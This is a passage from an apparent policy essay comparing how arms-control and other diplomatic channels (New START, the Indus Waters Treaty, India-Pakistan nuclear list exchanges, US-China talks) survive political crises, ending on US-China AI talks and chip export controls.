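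The commission was much less successful at settling serious accusations. Washington complained that a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, broke the ABM treaty, and the commissioners never resolved the complaint. Such disputes contributed to President Reagan's decision in May 1986 to stop observing the SALT II limits. Moscow then used its right to call a special session, and the Americans planned to present their evidence of Soviet violations again there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Soviets Open Special SALT Meeting*.

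Duffy and Loukiantzev describe 1981 to 1987 as a period with more controversy over old agreements than progress towards new ones, but they count both the commission and the naval reviews as productive. That seems fair for small technical disputes. The commission kept meeting throughout, but it could not save the limits it oversaw once an American president wanted to drop them.

### A list and a river

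India and Pakistan have a much simpler arrangement. In an agreement signed on 31 December 1988, they promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations and to tell each other every 1 January which installations this covers. Pakistan's foreign ministry gives its list to an Indian diplomat in Islamabad, and India's gives its list to a Pakistani diplomat in New Delhi, according to the Pakistani ministry's *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026). They do this at the same time, so neither side has to go first. Neither has to travel, negotiate or host the other.

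India and Pakistan first exchanged lists of their nuclear installations in 1992 and have done so every year since, despite the Kargil war of 1999. They fought again from 7 to 10 May 2025, and relations stayed in what Rediff's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (2026) called a "deep freeze". On 1 January 2026 they still exchanged the nuclear lists, along with lists of the prisoners they were holding. India's state broadcaster reported in News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) that this was the 35th consecutive exchange of nuclear lists.

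The Indus Waters Treaty had lasted even longer. India and Pakistan signed it in 1960 after nine years of negotiation, with the World Bank as a third signatory. Pakistan got the three western rivers, which carry about 80 per cent of the basin's water. India got the three eastern rivers, plus limited rights to irrigate, store water and generate power on the western ones. On 22 April 2025 militants killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. The next day India put the treaty "in abeyance".

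The word "abeyance" does not appear in the treaty, which allows the two states only to modify it or end it. The water-politics scholar Naho Mirumachi argues that the treaty is still legally in place, according to *You Cannot Put a River in Abeyance* (King's Global Affairs, 2026). Writing in a Pakistani newspaper, Ali (*Beyond abeyance*, 2026) finds no legal justification for India's decision to hold the treaty in abeyance. India has nevertheless kept to that decision. In May 2026 it rejected as null and void an arbitration award on how much water its dams may hold back. In June its foreign ministry repeated that the treaty would remain in abeyance until Pakistan "completely stops cross-border terrorism" (IANS, *Indus Water Treaty remains in abeyance over Pakistan's support for cross-border terrorism*, 2026).

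The treaty's suspension is a clear case of linkage. An Indian commentary, The Week's *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026), presents it as a signal that terrorism and normal cooperation cannot continue together indefinitely. Nixon wrote much the same about Soviet conduct and arms talks in 1969.

Both arrangements faced the same crisis between the same two governments, so general hostility cannot explain why only one survived. The reason is probably that India had more to gain from suspending the treaty than from suspending the lists. Pakistan depends on rivers that reach it through Indian-controlled territory, so suspending the treaty puts pressure on Pakistan and does India little harm. Suspending the lists would put no special pressure on Pakistan, and would leave both countries less sure of which sites the other had promised not to attack.

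Many Indians also thought the water treaty itself was too generous to Pakistan, and their government had been signalling discontent for years before the Pahalgam attack. Suspending the treaty gave India a chance to use more of the western rivers' water, so terrorism may have been partly an occasion for changing a treaty it already disliked. But The Week's commentary notes that India cannot divert much water quickly, which makes the suspension more of a political signal than an immediate threat to Pakistan's supply.

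### New START, one duty at a time

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The two states signed it in 2010, and it took effect in 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its duties stopped at different times. The two states also had an older agreement to announce missile launches.

| Duty | Who carried it out and how often | What happened |
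|---|---|---|
| Inspections of nuclear bases | Specialist inspectors, up to 18 visits a year by each side | Both sides paused them in March 2020 and never resumed them |
| Bilateral consultative commission | Diplomats and technical experts, normally twice a year | It never met after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 |
| Data, notifications and recordings from missile tests | Government offices, throughout the year | Russia stopped in February 2023 and the United States followed |
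| Limits on weapons | The armed forces, continuously | Both governments said they would observe them until February 2026 |
| Launch notices under a separate 1988 agreement | Government offices, before each launch of a long-range missile | They continued after Russia suspended New START |

The United States and Russia first suspended New START inspections in March 2020, because of COVID-19 rather than a dispute. In February 2021, days before the treaty expired, they extended it for five years. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin set up a Strategic Stability Dialogue, in which officials discussed nuclear risks and what might follow the treaty.

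Washington suspended the Strategic Stability Dialogue within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. It did not suspend New START, and the two governments kept exchanging data and notifications for another year. This is what one would expect if existing obligations are more durable than talks about new agreements.

But inspections were still on hold, and restarting them needed a decision from both governments in the middle of a war. Washington tried to resume them in August 2022, and Moscow refused. According to SABC News's *Russia, US to hold first talks under nuclear treaty since Ukraine conflict*, Russia blamed travel restrictions that Western governments had imposed over the invasion. UPI (2022) attributed the refusal to American support for Ukraine. Moscow could have meant both, but the travel restrictions would be a practical complaint about New START itself,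 since inspectors have to be able to reach the bases, while refusing over American support for Ukraine would be linkage.

The treaty's commission was due to meet in Cairo on 29 November 2022 to discuss inspections, in what would have been its first meeting since the invasion. The day before, Russia postponed the meeting without giving a reason, according to Bloomberg's *Russia, US Put Off First Arms-Treaty Talks Since Ukraine War* (2022). Washington said it was ready to reschedule as soon as possible, but the meeting never took place.

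On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START. He cited American support for Ukraine, and Russia would resume the treaty only if Washington ended that support, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. He also wanted France and Britain to join future arms control talks. That demand concerned nuclear weapons, but the one about Ukraine linked the treaty to a separate dispute, and Washington was never likely to accept it.

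Russia stopped its exchanges of data, notifications and test recordings. The United States called the suspension "irresponsible and unlawful", according to NTI, a nuclear security organisation. Washington then withheld similar information from Moscow as a countermeasure, which in international law is a step that would normally break an obligation but is meant to make another state return to its own. Russia did not return to compliance, so the countermeasures restored none of the exchanges and left both sides knowing less.

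Moscow said it would still keep to the limits on warheads, missiles and bombers. The Russian foreign ministry later described this as a voluntary commitment and said Washington had made a similar one, according to BusinessDay. Russia had an interest in keeping to the limits as long as the United States did too, because the alternative was an expensive race to load more warheads onto existing missiles. Keeping to them also required no meeting with American officials. The SALT II ceilings had lasted for years without ratification for much the same reason. But with the inspectors gone, neither government could check the other's warhead count as well as before.

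The launch notices probably survived Putin's suspension of New START because they had their own agreement. In 1988 Washington and Moscow promised to tell each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. After some confusion in March 2023, Moscow confirmed that it would keep doing so. Stopping would have been reckless, since a radar operator who sees an unannounced missile has only minutes to work out what it is. If only New START had required the notices, Putin would have had to make a special exception to keep them.

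### After the treaty expired

In September 2025 Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. Washington did not respond, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Shortly beforehand, Liang and Kimball (2026) had pointed out in *New START on the Brink* that no talks on a successor were in prospect.

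Ukraine was only part of the reason New START expired. On the day of expiry, President Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026). The next day Thomas DiNanno, the senior State Department official for arms control, said that a treaty with "only one nuclear power" was inappropriate, according to RFE/RL. Washington wanted to include other nuclear states and proposed multilateral talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Disagreement about arms control itself was therefore much of the reason for the expiry, which makes it weaker evidence of linkage than the suspension in 2023.

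The two governments were also still talking. As New START ran out, American and Russian officials meeting in Abu Dhabi for negotiations on the war in Ukraine agreed to restore a high-level military channel suspended since the autumn of 2021, according to gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026). The war had contributed to the treaty's collapse, but the negotiations to end the war gave the two countries' generals a reason to resume contact.

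Arms control talks did not follow. In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said they should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, Blinova reported for the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). But on 20 November Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told RIA Novosti that there were no grounds to say nuclear arms control talks would resume.

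The end of New START also removed protections that get less attention than its warhead limits. Both sides had promised not to interfere with the satellites and other equipment each used to monitor the other. If an early-warning satellite stops working now, analysts are more likely to suspect an attack, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

### What seems to protect a channel

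A legal duty helped the naval review in 1980 because it gave a Pentagon lawyer an argument that admirals had to answer. Legal duties did not stop Russia from suspending New START or India from suspending the Indus treaty. Neither government formally ended its treaty, though New START expired before anyone revived it. A legal duty may therefore influence how a government stops cooperating more than whether it does.

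Fixed dates make it harder to let a channel lapse by neglect. They also give an angry government a predictable occasion to protest, as Weinberger showed in 1985. A schedule protects a channel best when it is never broken, even for a harmless reason. The pandemic interrupted both the naval reviews and the New START inspections in 2020. The navies met again in 2021, but the inspections had not resumed when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

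Channels run by lower-ranking officials have only sometimes survived a breakdown in relations. After the invasion of Ukraine, the US Coast Guard in Alaska and the Russian Border Guard kept cooperating on safety in the Bering Strait, including search and rescue, although they stopped joint exercises. Rosen (2022), in *Despite Ukraine war, US and Russia continue emergency cooperation*, called this one area of continued cooperation at a time when Western states were breaking off relations. New START inspectors were also specialists of modest rank, but that did not protect their work. A president who wants to make a point can stop a technical visit as easily as a summit, and gives up less by doing so.

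Low publicity may matter least to whether a channel lasts. The Standing Consultative Commission met in private and lasted, but the New START commission collapsed despite also meeting in private. India and Pakistan announce their exchange of lists every New Year's Day, and the publicity may even help the exchange continue, because either government would have to explain a missed year.

Comparing the lists with the Indus treaty suggests that equal benefit is the best protection for a channel, but equal terms on paper do not guarantee that both sides will value it equally in a crisis. New START gave both sides the same limits and the same number of inspections, but these terms were worth different amounts to them once Russia was at war. An inspection that was mildly awkward in 2019 could then look to Moscow like reconnaissance. In the speech announcing Russia's suspension of the treaty, Putin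 complained that Washington wanted to inspect Russian nuclear bases after Ukraine had attacked bomber airfields with what he saw as Western help.

This suggests that how much a duty reveals also matters. Launch notices and lists of nuclear sites give an enemy a little information that it needs to avoid a mistake. Naval reviews deal mostly with incidents that both sides have already seen. Inspections let an enemy's experts into a military base. An AI incident channel could fall anywhere in this range, depending on whether a government had to give only a warning or also explain how its system failed.

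Lehman's examples are harder to dismiss as trivial than the lists, because both navies changed what their crews did in dangerous encounters while their governments were barely talking. Another navy-to-navy channel might not do as well, and the comparable maritime talks between the United States and China have a much less steady record. Colin Gray's followers might still call the surviving channels trivial, and nobody has shown that the lists prevented an attack on a nuclear plant.

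## How China suspends and resumes talks with the United States

On 1 September 2021, Foreign Minister Wang Yi spoke by video link to John Kerry, President Biden's climate envoy, who was in Tianjin for talks with Chinese climate officials. Wang said that Washington wanted climate cooperation to be an "oasis" in the relationship, but that an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later turn to desert too. He added that the ball was in the American court and that cooperation could not be "one-way traffic", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021).

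Kerry wanted to keep climate apart from the other disputes because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether or not the two governments are talking. In Beijing in July 2023 he told Wang that climate was "a global issue, not a bilateral issue", Hong Kong Free Press reported. Wang repeated his view that climate cooperation could not be separated from the overall state of relations, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2023).

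Like Nixon in 1969, Wang did not distinguish between a prediction and a policy. Officials who distrust each other on everything else may stop making progress on climate on their own, or Beijing may order them to stop. Neither happened for eleven months after the warning, and in November 2021 the two governments issued a joint climate declaration at the UN conference in Glasgow. This does not clearly show that the climate talks were separate from other disputes, because that September the United States had let Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, go home from Canada, as Beijing had demanded in July. The White House said the Justice Department had acted independently. In August 2022 Beijing stopped the climate talks because of the dispute over Taiwan.

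### What Beijing stops and what it leaves running

Beijing had done this for years, mostly with military talks. Kurt Campbell, who ran Asia policy at the Pentagon in the late 1990s, warned in 2005 that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), suspended exchanges to send messages or retaliate. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* records his warning and many examples. The table lists the main suspensions since 2008, including one that Washington began.

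| Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Time to resumption | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan arms sales, October 2008 | Some military exchanges; non-proliferation talks | Economic and senior political dialogues; a leaders' meeting | Almost 5 months | A new American president took office |
| Taiwan arms sales, January 2010 | Some military exchanges; an arms-control consultation | Economic dialogue; a carrier's visit to Hong Kong; talks on missing soldiers | About 8 months for military exchanges | President Hu Jintao's state visit was approaching |
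| Taiwan arms sales, September 2011 | An admiral's visit; an army band's tour; two joint exercises | Annual defence consultations | 9 to 13 months for the visit, the tour and one exercise | Xi Jinping, then vice president, visited Washington |
| US indictment of PLA hackers, May 2014 | Cyber Working Group | Other defence talks | Never; the two sides agreed on a replacement after 16 months | Washington threatened sanctions |
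| Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | Three military channels; climate talks; four kinds of law-enforcement cooperation | Economic contacts; a leaders' meeting | Climate, 11 months; military, 15 months | Leaders met in Bali and then near San Francisco |
| Chinese balloon over the United States, February 2023 | The US secretary of state's visit; contact between defence ministers | Talks between senior diplomats | The visit, over 4 months; defence ministers, over a year | Senior officials met in Vienna; leaders met near San Francisco |
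| Taiwan arms sales, cited in July 2024 | Second round of arms-control consultations | AI talks and a defence ministers' meeting that May | No second round before Biden left office | – |

In 2008, Beijing suspended some talks with Washington over an arms sale to Taiwan but continued others. On 3 October the Bush administration told Congress of plans to sell Taiwan more than $6.4 billion in weapons, including 330 Patriot missiles and 30 Apache helicopters, according to the Arms Control Association's *Long-Delayed Arms Sales to Taiwan Announced*. Beijing called off senior military visits and exchanges on disaster relief until the end of November, a Pentagon spokesman said in Voice of America's *China Cancels, Postpones Military Contacts with US Over Taiwan Arms Sale Approval* (2008). It also stopped talks on non-proliferation. But the world was in a financial crisis, and Pacific Forum recorded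 that the two governments still held their economic and senior political dialogues that quarter. Hu also met President Bush in Peru.

According to The Washington Times (2008), Chinese Major General Qian Lihua said that military relations could return to normal only if Washington cancelled the sale and ended its exchanges with Taiwan's armed forces. Washington did neither. A Pentagon official, David Sedney, went to Beijing in December and failed to restart military exchanges with China. He returned in late February, five weeks after Barack Obama took office, and called his meetings the best set of talks he had experienced, even though the PLA was still complaining about the arms sales.

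The Washington Times (2010) reported that Obama offered Taiwan another $6.4 billion arms package in January 2010, including 60 Black Hawk helicopters and 114 Patriot missiles. Beijing announced that it would partly halt military exchanges and postpone a vice-ministerial consultation on strategic security and arms control, according to Xinhua's *China to halt military exchanges, punish U.S. companies for arms sales to* (2010). Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2010) said the cancellations "were expected". They also disrupted little, because most of the halted exchanges had not yet been scheduled. Admiral Mike Mullen, the senior American officer, said in February that he knew of no military activity that had been under way and then called off.

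Beijing threatened more than it carried out. The Mail & Guardian reported that the Foreign Ministry said it was "unavoidable" that cooperation on important international issues would suffer. Yet Hu attended Obama's nuclear security summit in April, and in June China voted for new UN sanctions on Iran. By September the PLA wanted to resume all exchanges.

Military talks are convenient for China to suspend because the PLA has never valued them as the Pentagon does. A 1999 Center for Naval Analyses study found that American officers hoped low-level contact would lead to strategic understanding, while their Chinese counterparts wanted agreement on strategy first. According to the study, the PLA also suspected that Washington used the contacts for intelligence and deterrence. Campbell later suggested that China deters opponents by keeping them uncertain, which works better the less the Americans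 understand about its forces. If that is right, the PLA loses almost nothing by suspending talks and may even benefit. This is the case in the earlier game where State B loses little by stopping the talks, so its threat to stop them is believable.

The cyber talks of 2013 are the closest precedent for a dialogue on a new technology. Civilian and military officials met as the Cyber Working Group in July and December of that year. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five PLA officers for stealing American companies' trade secrets, and Beijing suspended the group, which never met again. In September 2015, with Washington threatening sanctions just before a visit by Xi, the two governments agreed not to support such theft and set up a new dialogue on cybercrime. The dispute and the talks were both about hacking, so Beijing was not tying the talks to a separate issue, but the case shows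 that one side's enforcement of its own law can end talks on the same subject.

### The eight measures of August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House, landed in Taiwan on 2 August 2022. Three days later, the Chinese Foreign Ministry listed eight measures in response, in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). Beijing cancelled talks between theatre commanders, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, and meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It suspended climate talks and cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, criminal cases, transnational crime, and drugs.

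The maritime agreement is the nearest Chinese equivalent of the Soviet-American naval reviews. Beijing had already refused to hold the meeting due in October 2007, after an earlier round of US arms sales to Taiwan. The two sides also never agreed on what the meetings were for. The Americans wanted to discuss dangerous encounters at sea, while the PLA proposed in 2009 to change the agreement's charter and spend the time planning joint exercises. Soviet officers, by contrast, had wanted a naval review for its own sake.

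No economic channel was on the list. Three weeks after it came out, in the worst month for relations in years, regulators from the two countries signed a new agreement letting American inspectors examine the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. Beijing had a great deal at stake, because those companies risked losing their American listings without the agreement.

The measures came after Pelosi had left Taiwan, but they could still punish Washington and discourage future visits. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman called them necessary "as a warning to the provocateurs" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hua Chunying’s Regular Press Conference on August 5, 2022*, 2022).

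Beijing lifted its suspensions of talks one at a time. Xi and Biden met in Bali in November 2022, and full climate talks restarted when Kerry visited Beijing in July 2023. Kuramitsu (2023) reported in *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* that the two leaders agreed to reopen military channels when they met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. They also agreed to resume cooperation against illegal drugs.

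### The balloon

Relations had begun to recover after the Bali meeting when a large Chinese balloon drifted across the United States at the start of February 2023. The US government said the balloon was for spying, while China said it was a weather balloon that had blown off course. On 3 February Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing hours before he was due to leave, and the next day an American fighter shot the balloon down.

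In the balloon dispute, Washington acted first, calling off a visit to China by the secretary of state. The Biden administration argued for keeping arms control and climate apart from other disputes, but it did not extend that to this visit. The trip would have looked absurd to many Americans while the balloon was overhead. Putnam's point about domestic opinion also applies to dialogues that need no legislative vote.

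China's refusal to talk after the shootdown is more troubling. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but Beijing declined, and its defence ministry said Washington had not created a proper atmosphere for one. In February 2008 the two militaries had agreed to set up a hotline, and that May, when relations were tolerable, an American admiral used it to arrange aid after an earthquake in Sichuan. Fifteen years later, the Chinese minister would not talk during a military incident.

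If Beijing thinks the Americans take risks near its coast because they trust the hotline to get them out of trouble, it has a reason not to answer. Campbell described something similar at sea, where Washington wants to prevent crises and Beijing wants fewer American operations.

Blinken made his visit in June. Contact between the defence ministers took longer to resume, partly because of a separate grievance. The United States had imposed sanctions on Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, in 2018, and Beijing cited them when it refused a meeting with Austin in Singapore that June. Washington kept the sanctions, but they stopped being an obstacle in October 2023, when Beijing removed Li from office for reasons unrelated to the United States.

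### One round of arms-control consultations

On 6 November 2023 Sun Xiaobo, who headed arms control at the Chinese Foreign Ministry, met Assistant Secretary of State Mallory Stewart in Washington. It was the first such meeting in almost five years. Neither government had announced a suspension that would explain the gap.

The two sides wanted different things from the 2023 arms control talks. The Americans asked about China's nuclear forces, which the Pentagon expected to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. They also proposed notice of missile launches, a crisis hotline and measures to avoid collisions and misunderstandings in space. The Chinese Foreign Ministry didn't mention any of these proposals in its official summary, *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023). It listed treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and asked each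 side to respect the other's "sovereignty, security and development interests". A senior American official said afterwards that the delegation had not learned anything new.

Washington asked for a second round of talks but did not get one. By April 2024 Stewart was saying publicly that the United States would like to meet again. She pointed out in the Arms Control Association's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024) that China already had an agreement with Russia on notice of missile launches. China's own idea was a treaty in which nuclear states would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. Stewart said, rather coolly, that she would "love to ask" Chinese officials how such a promise fitted with their build-up. Liang and Kuramitsu (2024) report in *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* that on 15 May her superior, Bonnie Jenkins, told the Senate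 that China had declined a follow-on meeting and given no substantive response to the American proposals.

Beijing gave its reason two months later, on 17 July. Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that the United States had kept selling arms to Taiwan "over the past weeks and months", despite repeated protests, and had damaged trust in other ways. He said this had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the consultations, so China was holding off on discussing a new round. China would talk again, he said, but the United States had to respect China's core interests and "create necessary conditions" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). Five days earlier, Beijing had announced sanctions on six American arms companies over the same sales.

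Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, lists the arms sales to Taiwan that Washington had approved since the November meeting. It approved $300 million of military electronics and support in December and $75 million in February. It approved $300 million of spare parts for F-16 fighters on 5 June, and on 18 June it approved $360 million of drones and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target. Congress had also provided $2 billion in April to finance Taiwan's arms purchases.

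The State Department called the decision unfortunate. Its spokesman said China had "chosen to follow Russia's lead" in claiming that arms control could not proceed during other disputes, and warned that this would make an arms race more likely. DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) described the American policy as "compartmentalization", roughly what Nixon's predecessors meant by insulating arms talks. The comparison with Russia was fair, since Putin had suspended New START over Ukraine the year before, although China only declined further talks and did not break off existing treaty duties as Russia had.

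### Cause or pretext

In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, Kulacki (2024) writes that the arms sales were only part of the reason China suspended the talks. Gregory Kulacki worked on East Asian security for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, and he makes two distinct arguments.

Kulacki argues that Lin was complaining about far more than arms for Taiwan. Washington had named China a strategic competitor, imposed tariffs, restricted its access to technology and increased military activity around it. If he is right, China was still linking the talks to other disputes, but the link went beyond arms sales, and Washington could not have avoided the suspension by delaying a shipment of F-16 parts.

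Kulacki also argues that the talks had disappointed both sides. The Americans wanted openness about Chinese forces and got none, and he thinks the Chinese saw no sign that Washington would give up strategic competition. In March 2024 private experts from the two countries met in Shanghai. Hu Side, a former director of China's nuclear weapons laboratory, led the Chinese side. One long-standing Chinese participant told Kulacki's organisation that he had "lost heart" and that the chance to avoid an arms race had gone. Kulacki says the Chinese experts' views reached senior officials and very probably influenced the decision.

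Kulacki infers that last step and has no document to prove it. One detail in his account suggests otherwise. The Chinese brought 17 people to Shanghai and insisted on a 90-minute session for young scholars, although the Americans initially objected. A government that had given up on nuclear talks for good would be unlikely to train people for them.

The argument about disappointment is also supported by China's reluctance to discuss nuclear weapons long before the 2024 sales. The PLA would not set a date for a nuclear dialogue in June 2007. It held a single round of expert talks in April 2008 and still had not agreed to another by August 2010. When Defense Secretary Robert Gates proposed a strategic dialogue in 2011, his Chinese hosts agreed to "study" it. A single round with no follow-up was therefore a familiar result, regardless of what was happening over Taiwan.

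In May 2024, while China was refusing a second round of talks on nuclear weapons, it sent a delegation to Geneva to discuss AI, and its defence minister met Austin in Singapore. This suggests that the arms sales had not made China unwilling to hold security talks in general. The size of the sales doesn't explain much either. The four approvals came to just over $1 billion, about a sixth of the January 2010 package, yet the PLA resumed talks within eight months of that package.

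China had declined the follow-on meeting before either of the June sales, so those cannot have caused the original refusal. The December and February sales could have, since they came before the refusal and Lin's reference to "months" could include them.

If a dispute causes Beijing to suspend talks, the suspension should come soon after the dispute and interrupt talks that were already under way or planned. In 2010 Beijing postponed an arms-control consultation that it said was due soon, the day after the arms sale. In August 2022 it stopped regular meetings between climate officials three days after Pelosi landed in Taiwan. In 2024 there was no date or agenda for a second round, and Beijing's behaviour did not suddenly change. In July it merely explained a refusal that the Americans had been describing since the spring. Taiwan was surely a sincere grievance, but it is much less clear that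 Beijing would have held a second round without it.

The PLA has probably used Taiwan as an excuse before. In 2002 it stopped sending officers to an American security college in Hawaii, ostensibly because the college had begun to admit students from Taiwan. By 2010 the US military had concluded that this was a convenient complaint, since China had been sending civilians to the same college since 2008. In June 2010 the PLA refused to host Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, and Chinese officials cited American arms sales to Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service suggests another possible motive, which is that South Korea had just found that North Korea had sunk one of its warships, and Beijing was still supporting North Korea. The Chinese defence minister later said the reason for the refusal was scheduling.

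### China's case for linkage

Chinese officials' main complaint is that separating the issues lets Washington choose where to cooperate with China and where to contain it. The Biden administration said it would compete with China, cooperate with it or oppose it, depending on the subject. In July 2021 Vice Foreign Minister Xie Feng told an American visitor that this amounted to demanding cooperation when Washington wanted something from China, and cutting off supplies or imposing sanctions wherever it thought it had the advantage. Wang made the same objection when he spoke of one-way traffic. If Beijing agrees to keep talks on climate or nuclear risk apart from other disputes, it gives up a means of pressure on subjects where America is stronger and gets nothing in exchange.

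Wang told Kerry in 2023 that cooperation also needs "the understanding and support" of both peoples. This is close to Putnam's argument about ratification, applied to a state without elections. A Chinese official who appears friendly with an American envoy a week after an arms sale may have to justify it to colleagues, and perhaps to an angry public.

Distrust may also limit what talks can achieve. Chen Zhou, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, said in 2011 that Western armed forces treat openness as the way to build trust, while the PLA sees trust as a condition for openness. The weaker side has good reason to want trust first, because revealing a small arsenal shows the stronger side what it would need to destroy. When Washington asks for transparency first and says political disputes can be dealt with later, the PLA interprets this as a request for intelligence.

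Chinese officials argue that American provocation over Taiwan justifies China's response. Hua Chunying, the spokeswoman in 2022, asked whether Americans would tolerate a state seceding and another country arming it. In 2010 Liu Jiangyong, a scholar at Tsinghua University, said Washington had come to treat Chinese anger over arms sales as "a momentary squall", and that the consequences might be more serious this time. By that reasoning, suspensions that everybody expects and that soon end are too mild to influence Washington.

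The complaint about choosing where to cooperate is the strongest of these, especially where one side gains far more than the other from the cooperation. It is weaker for crisis lines, because a collision at sea can kill Chinese sailors as easily as American ones, and both sides benefit from talks that prevent one. Beijing also chooses where to cooperate. It kept the economic dialogues going in 2008 and signed the audit agreement in August 2022, while it was telling Washington that cooperation could not be divided up. In practice, both governments link talks to other disputes only when they can do without the talks.

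The Americans have not been consistent either. In January 2011 Michael Schiffer, a Pentagon official, said that military contacts should not serve as a reward or a punishment. He also said that nobody should view them as separate from the overall relationship, and it is hard to see how both positions could hold for long.

### Whether suspension has changed American policy

Beijing has made very little progress on its main demand, an end to US arms sales to Taiwan. Presidents of both parties have kept approving them, and the PLA has repeatedly returned to talks with its conditions unmet. In October 2009 General Xu Caihou listed four "obstacles" to better military relations: the arms sales, American operations in waters off the Chinese coast, a US law limiting what the PLA may see, and the Pentagon's annual reports on Chinese power. The Chinese defence minister, Liang Guanglie, was still citing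 the first three when he visited the United States in May 2012. Beijing's vaguer reference to "necessary conditions" in 2024 may reflect experience, since it is hard to show that a government has backed down from a condition it never defined.

Suspending military contacts also tends to hurt the wrong people. The Congressional Research Service notes that the suspensions especially affected the US Navy, the service that argued most for engagement with the PLA. They have never affected Taiwan, which asked for the US weapons.

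Suspending talks may have affected the timing of the arms sales more than their substance. Bush and Obama both let requests pile up and then notified Congress of several on one day, and Obama approved no major sales in 2009. The Carnegie analysts thought he had held back the 2010 package in the hope of Chinese support for sanctions on Iran. Critics warned that these delays raised hopes in Beijing of a change in policy and so worsened its reaction when the sales came.

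Washington made one fairly clear concession, on drugs. In 2020 the Commerce Department had put a Chinese police forensic institute on a trade blacklist over abuses against Uyghurs. Beijing complained that Washington could not expect help against the opioid fentanyl while the institute was listed. Washington removed it in November 2023, as the two countries' leaders agreed to resume cooperation. The concession was small, but fentanyl was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year, so Washington was under more pressure than Beijing to resume cooperation on drugs.

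It is harder to judge whether suspending talks discourages visits to Taiwan. Pelosi's successor, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California in April 2023 instead of going to the island. China's response to Pelosi's visit in August 2022 probably influenced his choice, but that response included firing missiles around Taiwan, which must have influenced him more than a cancelled meeting on maritime safety.

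A list of suspensions also leaves out cases where China didn't suspend talks because Washington had already given way. This may have happened in 2026, when Washington held back an arms package for Taiwan.

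## Why AI is hard to separate from other disputes

Beijing stopped the climate talks in August 2022 over Taiwan, an issue unrelated to climate. The AI talks have a further problem because Washington and Beijing are also quarrelling about AI itself, including who may buy the best chips and whether Chinese firms have copied American models. According to Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 1*, both governments increasingly treat AI as strategic infrastructure that needs tighter national control.

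Nuclear talks were also hard to separate from other disputes. The Cuban missile crisis was about nuclear missiles, and in 1983 Moscow walked out of the INF talks over the missiles under negotiation. The bigger difference between AI and nuclear weapons is commercial. Banks and hospitals buy AI but had no use for warheads, so limits on warheads deprived few companies of customers. The Soviet Union also didn't need American plutonium for its warheads, whereas Chinese companies still want American chips to train their models.

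### Chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China since 2022, but it has sometimes loosened those restrictions. In late 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, a powerful chip but not the newest. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse licences for such chips and began judging each application separately, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. On 31 May, about two weeks after Trump and Xi met in Beijing, the department confirmed that a 2023 licence requirement still covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

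The simplest way for Beijing to bring chips into the AI talks would be to offer a promise on AI safety in return for looser chip controls. Greer ruled this out in September for both chips and the machines that make them, although Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing has wanted to reopen these controls more consistently than any other issue. Beijing could also raise chips as a grievance, and Washington gave it a new one in November.

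### The rule of 19 November 2026

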